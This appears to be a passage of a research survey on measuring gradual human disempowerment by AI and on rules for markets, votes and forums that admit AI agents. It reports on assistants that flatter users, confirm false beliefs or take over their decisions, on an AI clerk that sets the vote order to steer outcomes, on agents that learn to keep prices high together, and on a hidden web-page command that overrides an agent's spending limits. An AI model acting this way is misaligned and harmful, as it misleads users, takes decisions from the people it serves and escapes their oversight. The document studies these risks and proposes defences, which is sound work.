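The researchers studied 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, from 12 to 19 December 2025. One Claude model removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because random guesses would pass 62.5% of the time if the human ratings were spread evenly across the levels.

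Most of the ratings describe the potential for disempowerment, because a transcript seldom reveals a person's real values or what they did next.

| Kind of potential | Moderate | Severe | Share rated severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | AI supports a doubtful belief | AI confirms a delusion or invents information | 0.076%, about 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | User regularly has AI judge right and wrong | User systematically leaves moral judgement to AI | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
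| Distorted actions | User regularly hands over some significant decisions | User hands over many decisions in different parts of life | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |

For a service with 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000 conversations. Signs of actual harm were rarer. Users appeared to have adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations and to have acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some had sent a partner or relative a message the AI drafted, then came back to say the message didn't sound like them. These figures are probably too low, since many people who regret following advice never tell the chatbot.

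About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with about 5% on health and less than 1% on software development. Software made up around 40% of all conversations. The overall rate would therefore fall if more programmers joined, even if the rate for conversations about relationships stayed the same.

The researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a change in topics can't be the whole explanation. But the people who leave ratings may have changed, or may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, and the study doesn't identify a cause.

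Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential. Their approval fell well below average when there were signs that they had acted against their values, but it stayed above average when they had adopted a false belief. People who don't notice they have been misled have no reason to complain, so satisfaction ratings are a poor way to detect the problem. The higher approval also fits Oberman's assumption that reliance raises approval, though the study didn't test that assumption.

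Anthropic's usual training signal may not be enough to remove disempowering behaviour. On 360 invented prompts, a model trained to score answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness scored disempowering answers neither much higher nor much lower than other answers. The study covers only one company's assistant, and others could do better or worse.

### Why transcripts can't show a society's loss

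Humanity has no central authority whose loss of control researchers could observe. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes humanity's loss of control as a build-up of local decisions to delegate, many of them sensible. A transcript shows one such decision at most. If an assistant's summary of an election sways one user in a hundred towards the same candidate, and a million voters read it, 10,000 votes change. Yet 99 of every 100 transcripts would show no effect, and the other would look like ordinary persuasion.

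Severe cases can't simply be added up to measure a social effect, since errors in opposite directions cancel out in a vote. Transcripts also leave out people outside the conversation, such as a bystander who can't book a room, a worker whose employer no longer needs him, or a trader whose bids arrive after two agents have settled the price.

### Spending, wages and web pages

Measures for a whole society have to come from other data. In the economy, the most direct candidate is the share of spending that agents decide, which Bain puts at 0.2% of worldwide e-commerce by value. A higher share wouldn't necessarily mean that people have less influence, because a shopper who sets a budget, compares three offers and approves one adds as much to the total as a shopper who never looks at what the agent buys. *a few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* argues that figures on AI use don't separate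 uses that empower people from uses that disempower them, and suggests adding interviews.

Payment companies could report separately how much agents spend without a person's approval, and how often people reject an agent's choice. A low rejection rate wouldn't prove that people were satisfied, just as the rarity of corrections by Habermolt users doesn't prove that they were satisfied with their agents.

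Labour's share of income indicates how much the economy still depends on people's work, which matters for the gradual disempowerment argument, but it doesn't show who receives the rest. If the share in American business fell from 54% to 40%, the other 60% might go to pension funds that belong to millions of workers, or to a few founders. That 60% would also combine income from AI with income from land, buildings and older machines, so an estimate of AI's own share would be more informative. Labour's share could even stay steady while people lost influence, if well-paid managers approved whatever their AI systems recommended.

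Bestvater, Smith and colleagues at the Pew Research Center give the broadest count for culture in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026). They ran an AI detector on 490,000 English-language web pages from 2021 to 2026. In a sample of 10,000 pages from July 2026, 10% showed significant signs of AI authorship. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was over a third. In 2026, about 9% of .com pages were flagged, compared with around 1% of .edu and .gov pages.

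The detector also flagged about 1% of .com pages from early 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so about one percentage point of the .com figure is probably false alarms, and the rates for universities and government are too low to draw much from. Pages also count equally however many people read them, so the figure measures what is available online, not what shapes people's opinions.

Detectors can also miss AI-written text. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) estimated that by late 2024, AI had helped to write about 18% of the text in financial complaints from American consumers, up to 24% in corporate press releases and nearly 14% in United Nations press releases. Growth had levelled off by then, either because people had stopped adopting AI for such writing or because newer models had become harder to detect. The data are consistent with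 both explanations.

### From comments to rules

The share of public comments that AI writes is a possible indicator for politics, and so far it has varied widely. IBTimes UK reported that machines produced 76% of the responses to the British consultation on vaping. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* examined 144 comments sent to the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecoms regulator, on two technical matters. It classed two as written entirely by AI and 131 as entirely human. Companies and trade groups wrote most of the comments, and mass campaigns are more likely on popular issues.

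A single label for a whole comment can mislead. In one satellite company's comment, the detector found almost no AI text in the opening sections on the company's own position, but a good deal in later sections that proposed changes to reporting rules. The company may have used AI only as a drafting tool.

A large share of comments can also have no influence. Officials removed the machine-made responses to the UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation*, and the reported total of nearly 28,000 responses matches the number that remained.

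A better indicator would follow comments through to the decision. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) did this for American federal agencies, using 42.3 million comments and 22,400 final rules from 2016 to 2026. They used language models to match claims in comments with provisions in the rules. When a comment concerned a provision that the agency later modified, the agency adopted the comment's wording 11% of the time and expressed its substance in different words a further 12% of the time. For newly added provisions, the figures were 26% and 32%.

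These rates are approximate. People who checked 70 cases where the model had found adopted wording agreed with it in 80% of them. Similar wording also doesn't prove that the comment caused the change, because the agency might have got the same idea elsewhere. Still, the method measures something close to influence. If researchers tracked these rates separately for comments with and without signs of AI, they could see whether one kind was displacing the other.

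Spangher and colleagues also tested whose views AI reproduces when it comments on a proposed rule. Only 18% to 30% of the models' feedback matched points that real commenters had made. For most models, agreement was highest with government commenters (up to 68% of claims shared) and lowest with labour unions (as low as 26%). Telling the models to adopt a persona didn't remove the skew. A union member who asks a model for "a comment on this rule" might therefore submit someone else's priorities under her own name, though a union lawyer who tells the model exactly what to argue could avoid the problem.

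### Who can decide without whom

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) write that no widely accepted metrics exist for tracking the loss of human decision-making. They propose counting decisive coalitions, which are groups of members that can settle a decision together, and measuring how these coalitions are distributed, how small they can be, and how many people they contain.

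In a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions. If AI agents hold two seats, only one of the ten consists entirely of people, but the agents still can't decide anything alone. If agents hold three seats, they can decide everything without a human vote, and the two remaining people can't pass anything without an agent's vote. Increasing the agents' share of seats from 40% to 60% therefore reverses which side can decide alone.

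The method can apply to boards, courts and legislatures. Moon and Boudreaux recommend repeating the count over time, because each change on its own may not look alarming. At the extreme of their model, one minimal coalition decides everything. But the method requires establishing who really decides, which is harder in a company or a market than in a committee with written rules.

*Tracking AI Influence*, a website inspired by the gradual disempowerment argument, tries to gather indicators for the economy, culture and society in one place, which makes it easier to notice if several move together. However, more influence for AI doesn't always mean less for people, and there is no agreed way to combine such indicators into one score. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* expresses the gap between AI's capabilities and people's capacity to control them as a subtraction, but acknowledges that neither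 quantity has an agreed unit.

### Influence that is human only in form

All these measures can count a decision as human when AI has shaped it. Suppose three councillors must choose between a park, a library and a pool. They vote on two of the options, then vote between the winner and the third. Ada prefers the park, then the library, then the pool. Ben prefers the library, then the pool, then the park. Cleo prefers the pool, then the park, then the library. The park beats the library, the library beats the pool and the pool beats the park, each by two votes to one, so the option left out of the first vote always wins.

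If an AI clerk sets the order of the options, it chooses the outcome, even though people cast every vote, any two of them can still win a ballot, and no transcript contains bad advice. Moon and Boudreaux call this AI agenda control and include it among the ways people can lose influence. To detect it, an observer would have to record who chose and ordered the options as well as who voted.

Framing is harder to measure than the order of votes. Suppose 60 of 100 residents support a bus lane after reading an AI summary that starts with the benefits, but only 45 do when the summary starts with the drawbacks. Whoever chooses the order can then shift 15 votes. The town could detect this effect by showing each version to a random half of residents. It couldn't detect it from the official record alone, which would show only that 100 humans voted.

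Even that experiment can't measure how much of the influence is improper. People have always formed opinions with the help of newspapers, friends and party leaflets, so there is no uninfluenced opinion to compare with. *Who's in Charge?* comes closest to dealing with this, because it considers whether beliefs are accurate and judgements are the person's own, but its ratings can't show whether a chat affected someone's vote.

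Approvals raise the same problem. A manager who signs off 200 AI recommendations a day is formally in charge of all of them. An auditor could insert some clearly wrong recommendations and count how many the manager rejects. A reply to *a few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* warns that such tests focus on failures that are easy to anticipate. Reviewers may also spot a real problem and let it through, for instance because their employer fears legal liability.

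| Measure | Data needed | Domain | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | Which actions lead to which results | One person in a well-defined setting | Whether any of the results are worth having |
| Power to reach goals | A list of goals and the chance of reaching each | Users of one service | Goals that nobody listed or that AI has changed |
| Bystander disempowerment | A bystander's influence with and without the assistant | Shared spaces and resources | How people adapt to the assistant |
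| Advice-channel index | What the person could achieve alone, and how often they follow advice | One long relationship with an adviser | Changed wants and fading skills |
| Ratings of conversations | Transcripts | Users of one chatbot | Later actions and people outside the conversation |
| Agents' share of spending | Payment records | Economy | Whether the buyer set the terms or looked at the result |
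| Labour's share of income | National accounts | Economy | Who owns the capital and who makes the decisions |
| AI-written share of text | Web pages or comments, and a detector | Culture and consultations | How many people read it and whether it changes anything |
| Adoption of comments | Comments matched with final rules | Rule-making | Whether the view was the commenter's own |
| Decisive coalitions | Voting rules and a list of members | Committees and legislatures | Framing, and members that always vote together |

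## Design choices for markets, forums and votes that admit agents

By setting the order of the votes, the AI clerk could decide whether the three councillors chose a park, a library or a pool. The councillors can remove this power by drawing the order by lot, which gives each option a one-in-three chance. Few rules for AI agents are this easy to adopt. Most protect one group but disadvantage another, or work only if a second rule supports them.

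### Who may enter

An operator that wants to treat agents differently from people first has to know which participants are agents. An agent identifier is a credential that software can check and that links an agent to whoever launched it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends credentials that cover only stated tasks, expire after a set time and can't pass from one agent to another. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) presents ten principles from NIST, the American standards agency. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they would make each agent traceable to its launcher, keep its access minimal and temporary, and create records of its actions that it can't alter. NIST acknowledges that existing standards don't yet fully meet all ten.

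*AI Identity* (2026) reports that only 21.9% of organisations give agents identities of their own, while 45.6% run them on shared access keys. If five agents share a key and one orders the wrong goods, no one can tell from the log which agent placed the order.

Identifying agents doesn't reveal how many people are behind them. Security researchers could find only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an average of 88 agents each if those were all the people involved. Using many identities to look like many participants is called a Sybil attack, and it can defeat any rule that relies on counting participants.

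A personhood credential lets people prove that they are human and haven't already enrolled. Existing systems rely on body scans, links between acquaintances or evidence from a person's other accounts. *Concave is the New Linear* (Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues, 2026) describes three weaknesses. People may have to give up some privacy, those who can't or won't enrol lose their vote, and attackers can buy other people's credentials. Suppose credentials sell for $20 each and 1,000 extra votes would swing a $1 million grant. An attacker could swing the grant for $20,000, so the credentials barely protect it, although they would protect a vote with little at stake quite well. A credential also can't show that a human is using the account, because its owner can hand the account to an agent.

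Tracing agents to their owners lets someone be held responsible, but it also exposes what people buy and whom they deal with. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents can be accountable without losing anonymity, and points to China's national identity layer for agents, which uses "split-knowledge binding". Generally, this means that no single party holds the whole link between an agent and a person. For example, one office could know which number belongs to each agent, and another could know which person belongs to each number. Trading partners would see only the number, and the offices would combine their records after a serious complaint. The owner's privacy would then depend on the offices not combining them at other times.

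A forum can also reserve some stages for people. Agents could collect facts and draft options for a new bus route, and residents could then discuss and vote on them in a village hall. Residents might find it easier to agree without agents, as the all-human group did in the description game. But a human-only stage excludes residents who need AI to translate or to put their case in writing, unless the organisers provide other help. Residents could also still ask a chatbot for advice beforehand. A first, private ballot, held before any agent contributes, would at least let the organisers see later how far opinion had moved.

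### What other participants are told

Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to tell people when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless it is obvious. People who know they are dealing with an AI can be more careful about flattery or pressure and avoid mistaking 20 comments from one operator for the views of 20 neighbours.

Disclosing that an agent is an AI can reduce the earnings of the person it represents. Players labelled AI earned about 18% less in the three-person bargaining experiment, and describing them as acting for people didn't clearly help. Someone who uses an agent because of a disability or poor English would face that penalty in every negotiation. If disclosure were voluntary, only honest people who use agents would face it, so everyone would have a reason not to disclose. A disclosure rule therefore needs some way to verify who is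 an agent.

Operators can reduce the penalty by giving participants fewer opportunities to act on the label. In a sealed-bid auction the highest bid wins, whoever made it, and a shop with fixed prices charges agents and people the same. The operator can still require identifiers and keep them on file for disputes. This approach does not work in open discussion, where a speaker's identity is often part of the evidence. Ten residents who report damp in their flats give the landlord more evidence than ten agents that have read the same complaint. There is therefore a stronger case for a visible label in a forum than in an auction.

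### How fast the market runs

In 2010 an American company finished a cable, at an estimated cost of $300 million, that cut a message's round trip between New York and Chicago from 16 milliseconds to 13. Trading firms wanted the faster connection because most exchanges process orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Cramton, Budish and Shim instead propose frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then fill them together at a single price.

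Suppose Mia offers to sell 100 shares at $10.01. News then raises the value of each share to $10.10. Before Mia changes her offer, three firms see the news and send orders to buy within a few millionths of a second of one another.

| Order | Arrives | One at a time | In a batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia sells 100 at $10.01 or more | Before the news | Sells 100 at $10.01 | Sells 100 at $10.10 |
| Firm A buys 100 at up to $10.08 | First | Buys 100 at $10.01 | Buys nothing |
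| Firm B buys 100 at up to $10.10 | 5 millionths of a second later | Buys nothing | Buys 50 at $10.10 |
| Firm C buys 100 at up to $10.10 | 9 millionths of a second later | Buys nothing | Buys 50 at $10.10 |

When the exchange handles orders one at a time, Firm A makes $9 at Mia's expense because it arrived first. When the exchange handles them in a batch, the price rises until no firm is willing to pay more. At any price up to $10.08, the firms want 300 shares and Mia has 100. At $10.10, B and C still want 200 between them, so they split her 100 and Mia gets the full value. Firm A can do better next time by bidding more, but arriving sooner wouldn't help.

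Mia would also usually have time to correct her offer in a batch auction. In a continuous market, if she and the three firms are equally fast and all react to the news, her message has a one-in-four chance of arriving first. She loses the race three times out of four and has to cover that risk by charging ordinary investors more. In a batch auction, a firm that is three milliseconds faster than Mia has an advantage only if the news breaks during one particular three-millisecond stretch before the auction. If auctions run every tenth of a second, that stretch makes up 3% of the time.

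Ending speed races would save each investor only a little. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) cites an estimate that the races in large British shares cost about half a basis point, or 50 cents on a $10,000 trade. These costs add up because people trade so much, but exchanges have little reason to end the races because they also earn money by selling faster connections.

The best evidence on frequent auctions comes from Taiwan's stock exchange, which held them every five seconds until it switched to continuous trading in March 2020. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) compares the exchange's 100 largest stocks with similar stocks in South Korea, to separate the effect of the switch from that of the pandemic. After the switch, firms that kept standing offers in the market lost more to faster or better-informed traders, and trading became more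 expensive overall. For the less frequently traded of these stocks, other savings offset nearly all of the increase. Trading volume also rose, which benefits an exchange that charges by volume.

*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) reports newer research on the same switch, with results more favorable to continuous trading. Small and medium-sized stocks became easier to trade and their prices more accurate, but faster traders captured more of the gains and individual investors in smaller stocks lost more. The two results are compatible because the earlier one covers only the largest stocks, but they suggest that a single rule for every stock would be a mistake.

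Aldridge's main objection is that no new price can form between auctions. Existing European batch auctions avoid much of this problem by using prices from other markets, and regulators found that 99.9% of the orders in them followed such a reference price. If every market switched to batches, there would be no continuous price to follow. Markets could instead auction the right to go first. *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races* (2025) proves, in a mathematical model, that traders then spend less on speed in total, because the losers of the auction stop trying to keep up. The winner's money goes to the seller of the right instead of being spent on cables, but the advantage still goes to whoever can pay for it.

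A tenth of a second is also too short for a person, who needs about twice that long to react. Such auctions make trading fairer among machines without giving people time to take part. A market for holiday flats or courier jobs could collect offers for an hour, which would give a courier on a bicycle time to answer. Longer intervals let more people take part but make everyone wait, so they suit holiday bookings much better than urgent repairs such as a burst pipe.

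Batching also doesn't make agents compete honestly. *Fundamental market design as a layer of AI-agent alignment* (2026) warns that agents may learn to delay, withdraw their offers or avoid competing too hard. Sellers that meet in every auction can still learn to keep prices high.

### How much each agent counts

A cap on agents' share of the vote limits how far a bloc of similar delegates can decide the result. In the earlier example, 70 people are evenly divided and 30 delegates all vote yes. To cap the delegates at 10% of the total, the organiser would count each of their votes as about a quarter of a vote. Yes would then win about 80% of the time, down from over 99.9%. The cap considerably reduces the bloc's influence, but 10% of the vote is still powerful when everyone else is evenly split.

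The cap also fails if agents can pass as people. If ten of the 30 register as human, their votes count in full, and the bloc's share more than doubles, to 21%. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) find in *Toward Web 4.0* that no DAO currently enforces a limit on AI voting power. They point out that such a limit requires a reliable way to tell agents from people and to count each of them once, which no current standard guarantees. A cap also reduces the voting power of people whose delegates represent them accurately.

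Reducing the influence of large holders has the same weakness. Under quadratic voting, someone with 10,000 tokens gets the square root of that, or 100 votes. If opening a wallet and voting from it costs one token, the same person can open 5,000 wallets with one token left in each and cast 5,000 votes. Bennett and colleagues prove that this works for any such rule when the number of votes depends only on what is in each wallet and each extra wallet costs a fixed amount. With cost c per wallet, an attacker with a tokens gets about

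a / (2√c)

votes under quadratic voting. Doubling the attacker's tokens doubles the votes, which is just what the square root was supposed to prevent. Higher fees reduce the total but don't change this pattern.

Bennett and colleagues replayed ten proposals from each of five large DAOs under different voting rules. Under one token, one vote, an attacker would need $302.6 million of tokens to match all the votes cast at Uniswap, a currency exchange run on a blockchain. Under quadratic voting, the attacker would need about $75,000 of tokens if they were split among many wallets. The same sum in a single wallet would provide only 0.38% of the votes required. The calculation assumes that honest holders don't split their tokens or turn out in greater numbers to resist, so a real attack would probably cost more. But the gap is wide enough that quadratic voting would be dangerous without some check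 on identity.

A DAO could require proposals to pass two votes, one quadratic and one weighted by tokens held. An attacker would then need many tokens as well as many wallets, but large holders would regain a veto. The DAO could instead require approval from a minimum number of verified people, which brings back the weaknesses of personhood credentials.

Forums can make newcomers earn influence. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) gives new accounts the lowest voting weight and raises it only after reviewers approve their contributions. But creating an agent costs almost nothing, and 51 new agents can outvote an established member who has 50 times a newcomer's weight. *Deliberative Curation* concludes that forums also need other measures, such as limits on how fast accounts can join.

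*Virtual Agent Economies* suggests giving every user's agent the same budget in a special currency to bid for shared goods, an idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Suppose Nils and Petra share a van and a workshop, and Nils mostly needs the van while Petra mostly needs the workshop. An equal split would give each of them half the hours of both. With equal budgets, Nils's agent can outbid Petra's for the van, and hers can outbid his for the workshop. The result passes what Dworkin called the envy test if neither would prefer the other's hours and leftover currency to their own.

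Giving every agent an equal budget doesn't make agents equally good at bidding, and people without an agent get nothing unless someone sets aside a share for them. Users can also gain credits by registering more agents. If each agent gets 100 credits and one of ten users registers five agents while the others register one each, that user holds 500 of the 1,400 credits, or 36% instead of 10%. Budgets therefore have to go to verified people, who can divide them among as many agents as they like.

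### How alike the agents are

Operators can limit correlated choices by admitting agents that run on different models. If the choices of agents that share a model have a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 of these agents count as only about 10 independent ones. If five models each ran 200 of the agents and different models' choices were uncorrelated, the 1,000 would count as about 48. But if the correlation between models were 0.05, they would count as only about 16. Models that developers train on similar text may well make similar mistakes, so operators should measure the correlation between models as well as count them.

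Variety also doesn't reliably prevent collusion or bubbles, as the experiments with mixed groups of sellers and traders showed. It conflicts with fairness too, because a platform that assigned different models to keep choices varied would give some people a worse one. If everyone used the best available model, nobody would lose money because of a weaker agent, but their choices would be more correlated.

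Giving agents different information can be easier than making the agents themselves different. In the road experiment, warning only some agents about congestion worked much better than warning all of them. A navigation service could do the same by choosing at random each morning which drivers' agents to warn. No driver would be at a lasting disadvantage, but the service would have to admit that it withholds information on purpose. Withholding information would be much harder to defend in a market for essential goods or during an evacuation.

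### Who confirms a decision

Asking the principal to approve every purchase would catch some mistakes, but it would use up much of the time the agent saves. It is better to require approval only for purchases above a set amount. If an agent makes 90 purchases of $10 and ten of $200 in a month, then with a $50 threshold the principal would review ten purchases that account for 69% of the money. The agent also needs a monthly limit, because otherwise it could spend thousands of dollars on purchases below the threshold.

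The payment system should enforce these limits. If they are set only in the agent's instructions, a hidden command on a web page could make the agent ignore them. One of NIST's principles is to keep what an agent may do separate from what it decides to try.

People often approve things without checking. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked visitors to online software shops and found that only one or two shoppers in 1,000 opened the licence agreement. Few Habermolt users ever corrected the agents that wrote and voted for them. Neither result comes from a payment screen, where people may take more care, and neither shows that people missed anything they would have objected to.

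The screen's design can make a large difference. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) studied more than 25 million browser security warnings. Chrome users clicked past 70% of warnings about insecure connections but only about a quarter of those about malware and fake sites. Firefox users clicked past about a third and a tenth, respectively. An agent's approval screen might get more attention if it appeared rarely and stated the one fact most likely to matter, such as "This ticket can't be refunded."

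If people don't check an agent's purchases beforehand, they need a way to undo them. Consumers in the European Union usually have 14 days to return goods they bought online, without giving a reason. But this right doesn't cover flights or hotel rooms for particular dates. Travel was the largest category of spending by agents using Stripe's wallet, so the right wouldn't cover many of the purchases people currently delegate.

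Extending the right would have drawbacks. Free cancellation lets an agent reserve a table at every restaurant in town. A restaurant could allow free cancellation for an hour after booking, which is long enough to correct a mistake, and charge a deposit after that. Many DAOs already wait a set period between approving a proposal by vote and carrying it out. The delay gives members time to notice that their delegates supported something harmful, but it also slows urgent repairs.

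### Who answers for the agent

Estate agents and lawyers owe their clients a duty of loyalty, which generally prohibits them from taking secret commissions. Software isn't a legal person, so the law would have to place this duty on the company that provides the AI agent. The duty could require the company to disclose every payment it receives from sellers, or ban it from ranking products by those payments. Regulators could test compliance by sending the AI agent the same request with and without a sponsored product among the options.

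Such a ban could end some free agents, because advertising pays for them, and people who couldn't afford a subscription might end up with a weaker agent or none. Agents can also harm others while being completely loyal to their principals, as the agents that booked every table did. Lawyers face a similar conflict, so they may argue hard for a client but may not lie to the court. A duty of loyalty for AI agents would need similar limits, such as a ban on bookings the agent doesn't expect its principal to use.

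*AI Identity* reports that no jurisdiction has a liability framework specifically for autonomous agents. Courts can still use existing law to decide who pays when an agent makes a mistake. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about a discount. Xia and colleagues describe harder cases, such as an agent that votes for a faulty software change and costs a DAO's members money. The model's developer, the agent's operator and the DAO could all blame one another.

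The European Union has dropped a proposed directive on AI liability, but its new product liability rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Makers of defective software will have to pay for injuries, damaged property and lost data even if they weren't careless. The rules don't cover purely financial losses, so a customer whose agent books a speaking slot at Davos that the customer can't afford would have to rely on contract or consumer law.

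Who pays for agents' mistakes also affects how many happen. Suppose a check costs a provider 50 cents per purchase and prevents one $100 mistake in every 100 purchases, saving an average of $1 per purchase. If users bear the losses and can't compare providers' error rates, the provider has little reason to add the check. If the provider bears all the losses, it will add the check, but users will have less reason to set sensible spending limits. Making the provider pay for any purchase that breaks the user's stated limits would give both a reason to be careful.

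### When shops share pricing software

The main American law against cartels prohibits agreements between competitors, but not a high price that each seller chooses alone. In August 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing software. The hotels had decided separately to use it, and the customers who sued no longer claimed that the software pooled the hotels' confidential information.

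Regulators have had more success where price recommendations draw on competitors' private data. In November 2025 RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, agreed to a proposed settlement with the Justice Department. The company would stop using competitors' private data to set current rents, and would train its models on such data only once it was at least a year old.

Some states go further. Since December 2025, New York has banned landlords from setting rents with software that coordinates prices among them. A California law that took effect in January 2026 covers every industry. It prohibits using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and pressuring another business to adopt the algorithm's prices. The EU's highest court ruled in 2016 that travel agencies sharing a booking system could be liable if they knew about a message on it capping discounts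 and didn't distance themselves from it.

These rules suit software that links competitors, but they fit poorly when shops independently install agents that learn to keep prices high by watching one another, as the language models did in simulations. A rule against high prices alone would also penalize shops that raised prices because their costs rose. A regulator could instead require large sellers to keep their agents' instructions and past decisions, then test whether the agents punish a rival's price cut. Small businesses would probably need to be exempt because the records would be expensive for them to keep.

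### Teaching agents local norms

Laws and platform rules can't cover every situation. Suppose a retailer's agent is choosing between suppliers, and a local official hints that it should avoid a supplier who opposes the official's re-election. Or suppose a supplier's salesperson insults a political party. Communities may disagree about whether either should affect the agent's choice, and a model developer on another continent is badly placed to decide for them.

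The Knight First Amendment Institute has published a proposal for "Model Specification Institutions", which would decide how AI agents should behave. A community would choose the members of a citizens' assembly, expert panel or jury by its own democratic procedures, instead of letting AI companies pick them. The members would write a document describing acceptable behaviour for agents and judge example cases. Developers could train agents on those judgements, and agents could send the institution difficult questions as they worked. Either a jury would answer these questions or software would predict the jury's answer, and juries would regularly judge real cases to keep the predictions accurate.

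A retailers' association could set up a voluntary institution of this kind to keep political pressure out of members' purchasing. A state could run another to tell agents whether a court order against a supplier is valid. The proposal also includes certificates that confirm an agent has passed behavioural tests, and reputation records that warn others about agents that break the rules.

An agent is competent, as the term is used here, if it predicts which actions others will punish and avoids them. It is compliant if it follows the community's rules even when nobody would notice a violation. Reputation records encourage competence much more than compliance because they contain only what someone reported. Testing compliance would require staged situations in which an agent could break a rule without apparent risk.

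The proposal is a research plan, so its benefits are untested. A jury may be slow, a prediction of its verdict may be wrong, and small communities may lack the resources for either. Shared guidance also makes agents more alike, which is useful when every agent should refuse a bribe. But if the institution misjudges an honest supplier, hundreds of agents could drop that supplier on the same day. The supplier would need a quick way to appeal to people, and retailers would need to be free to overrule the guidance.
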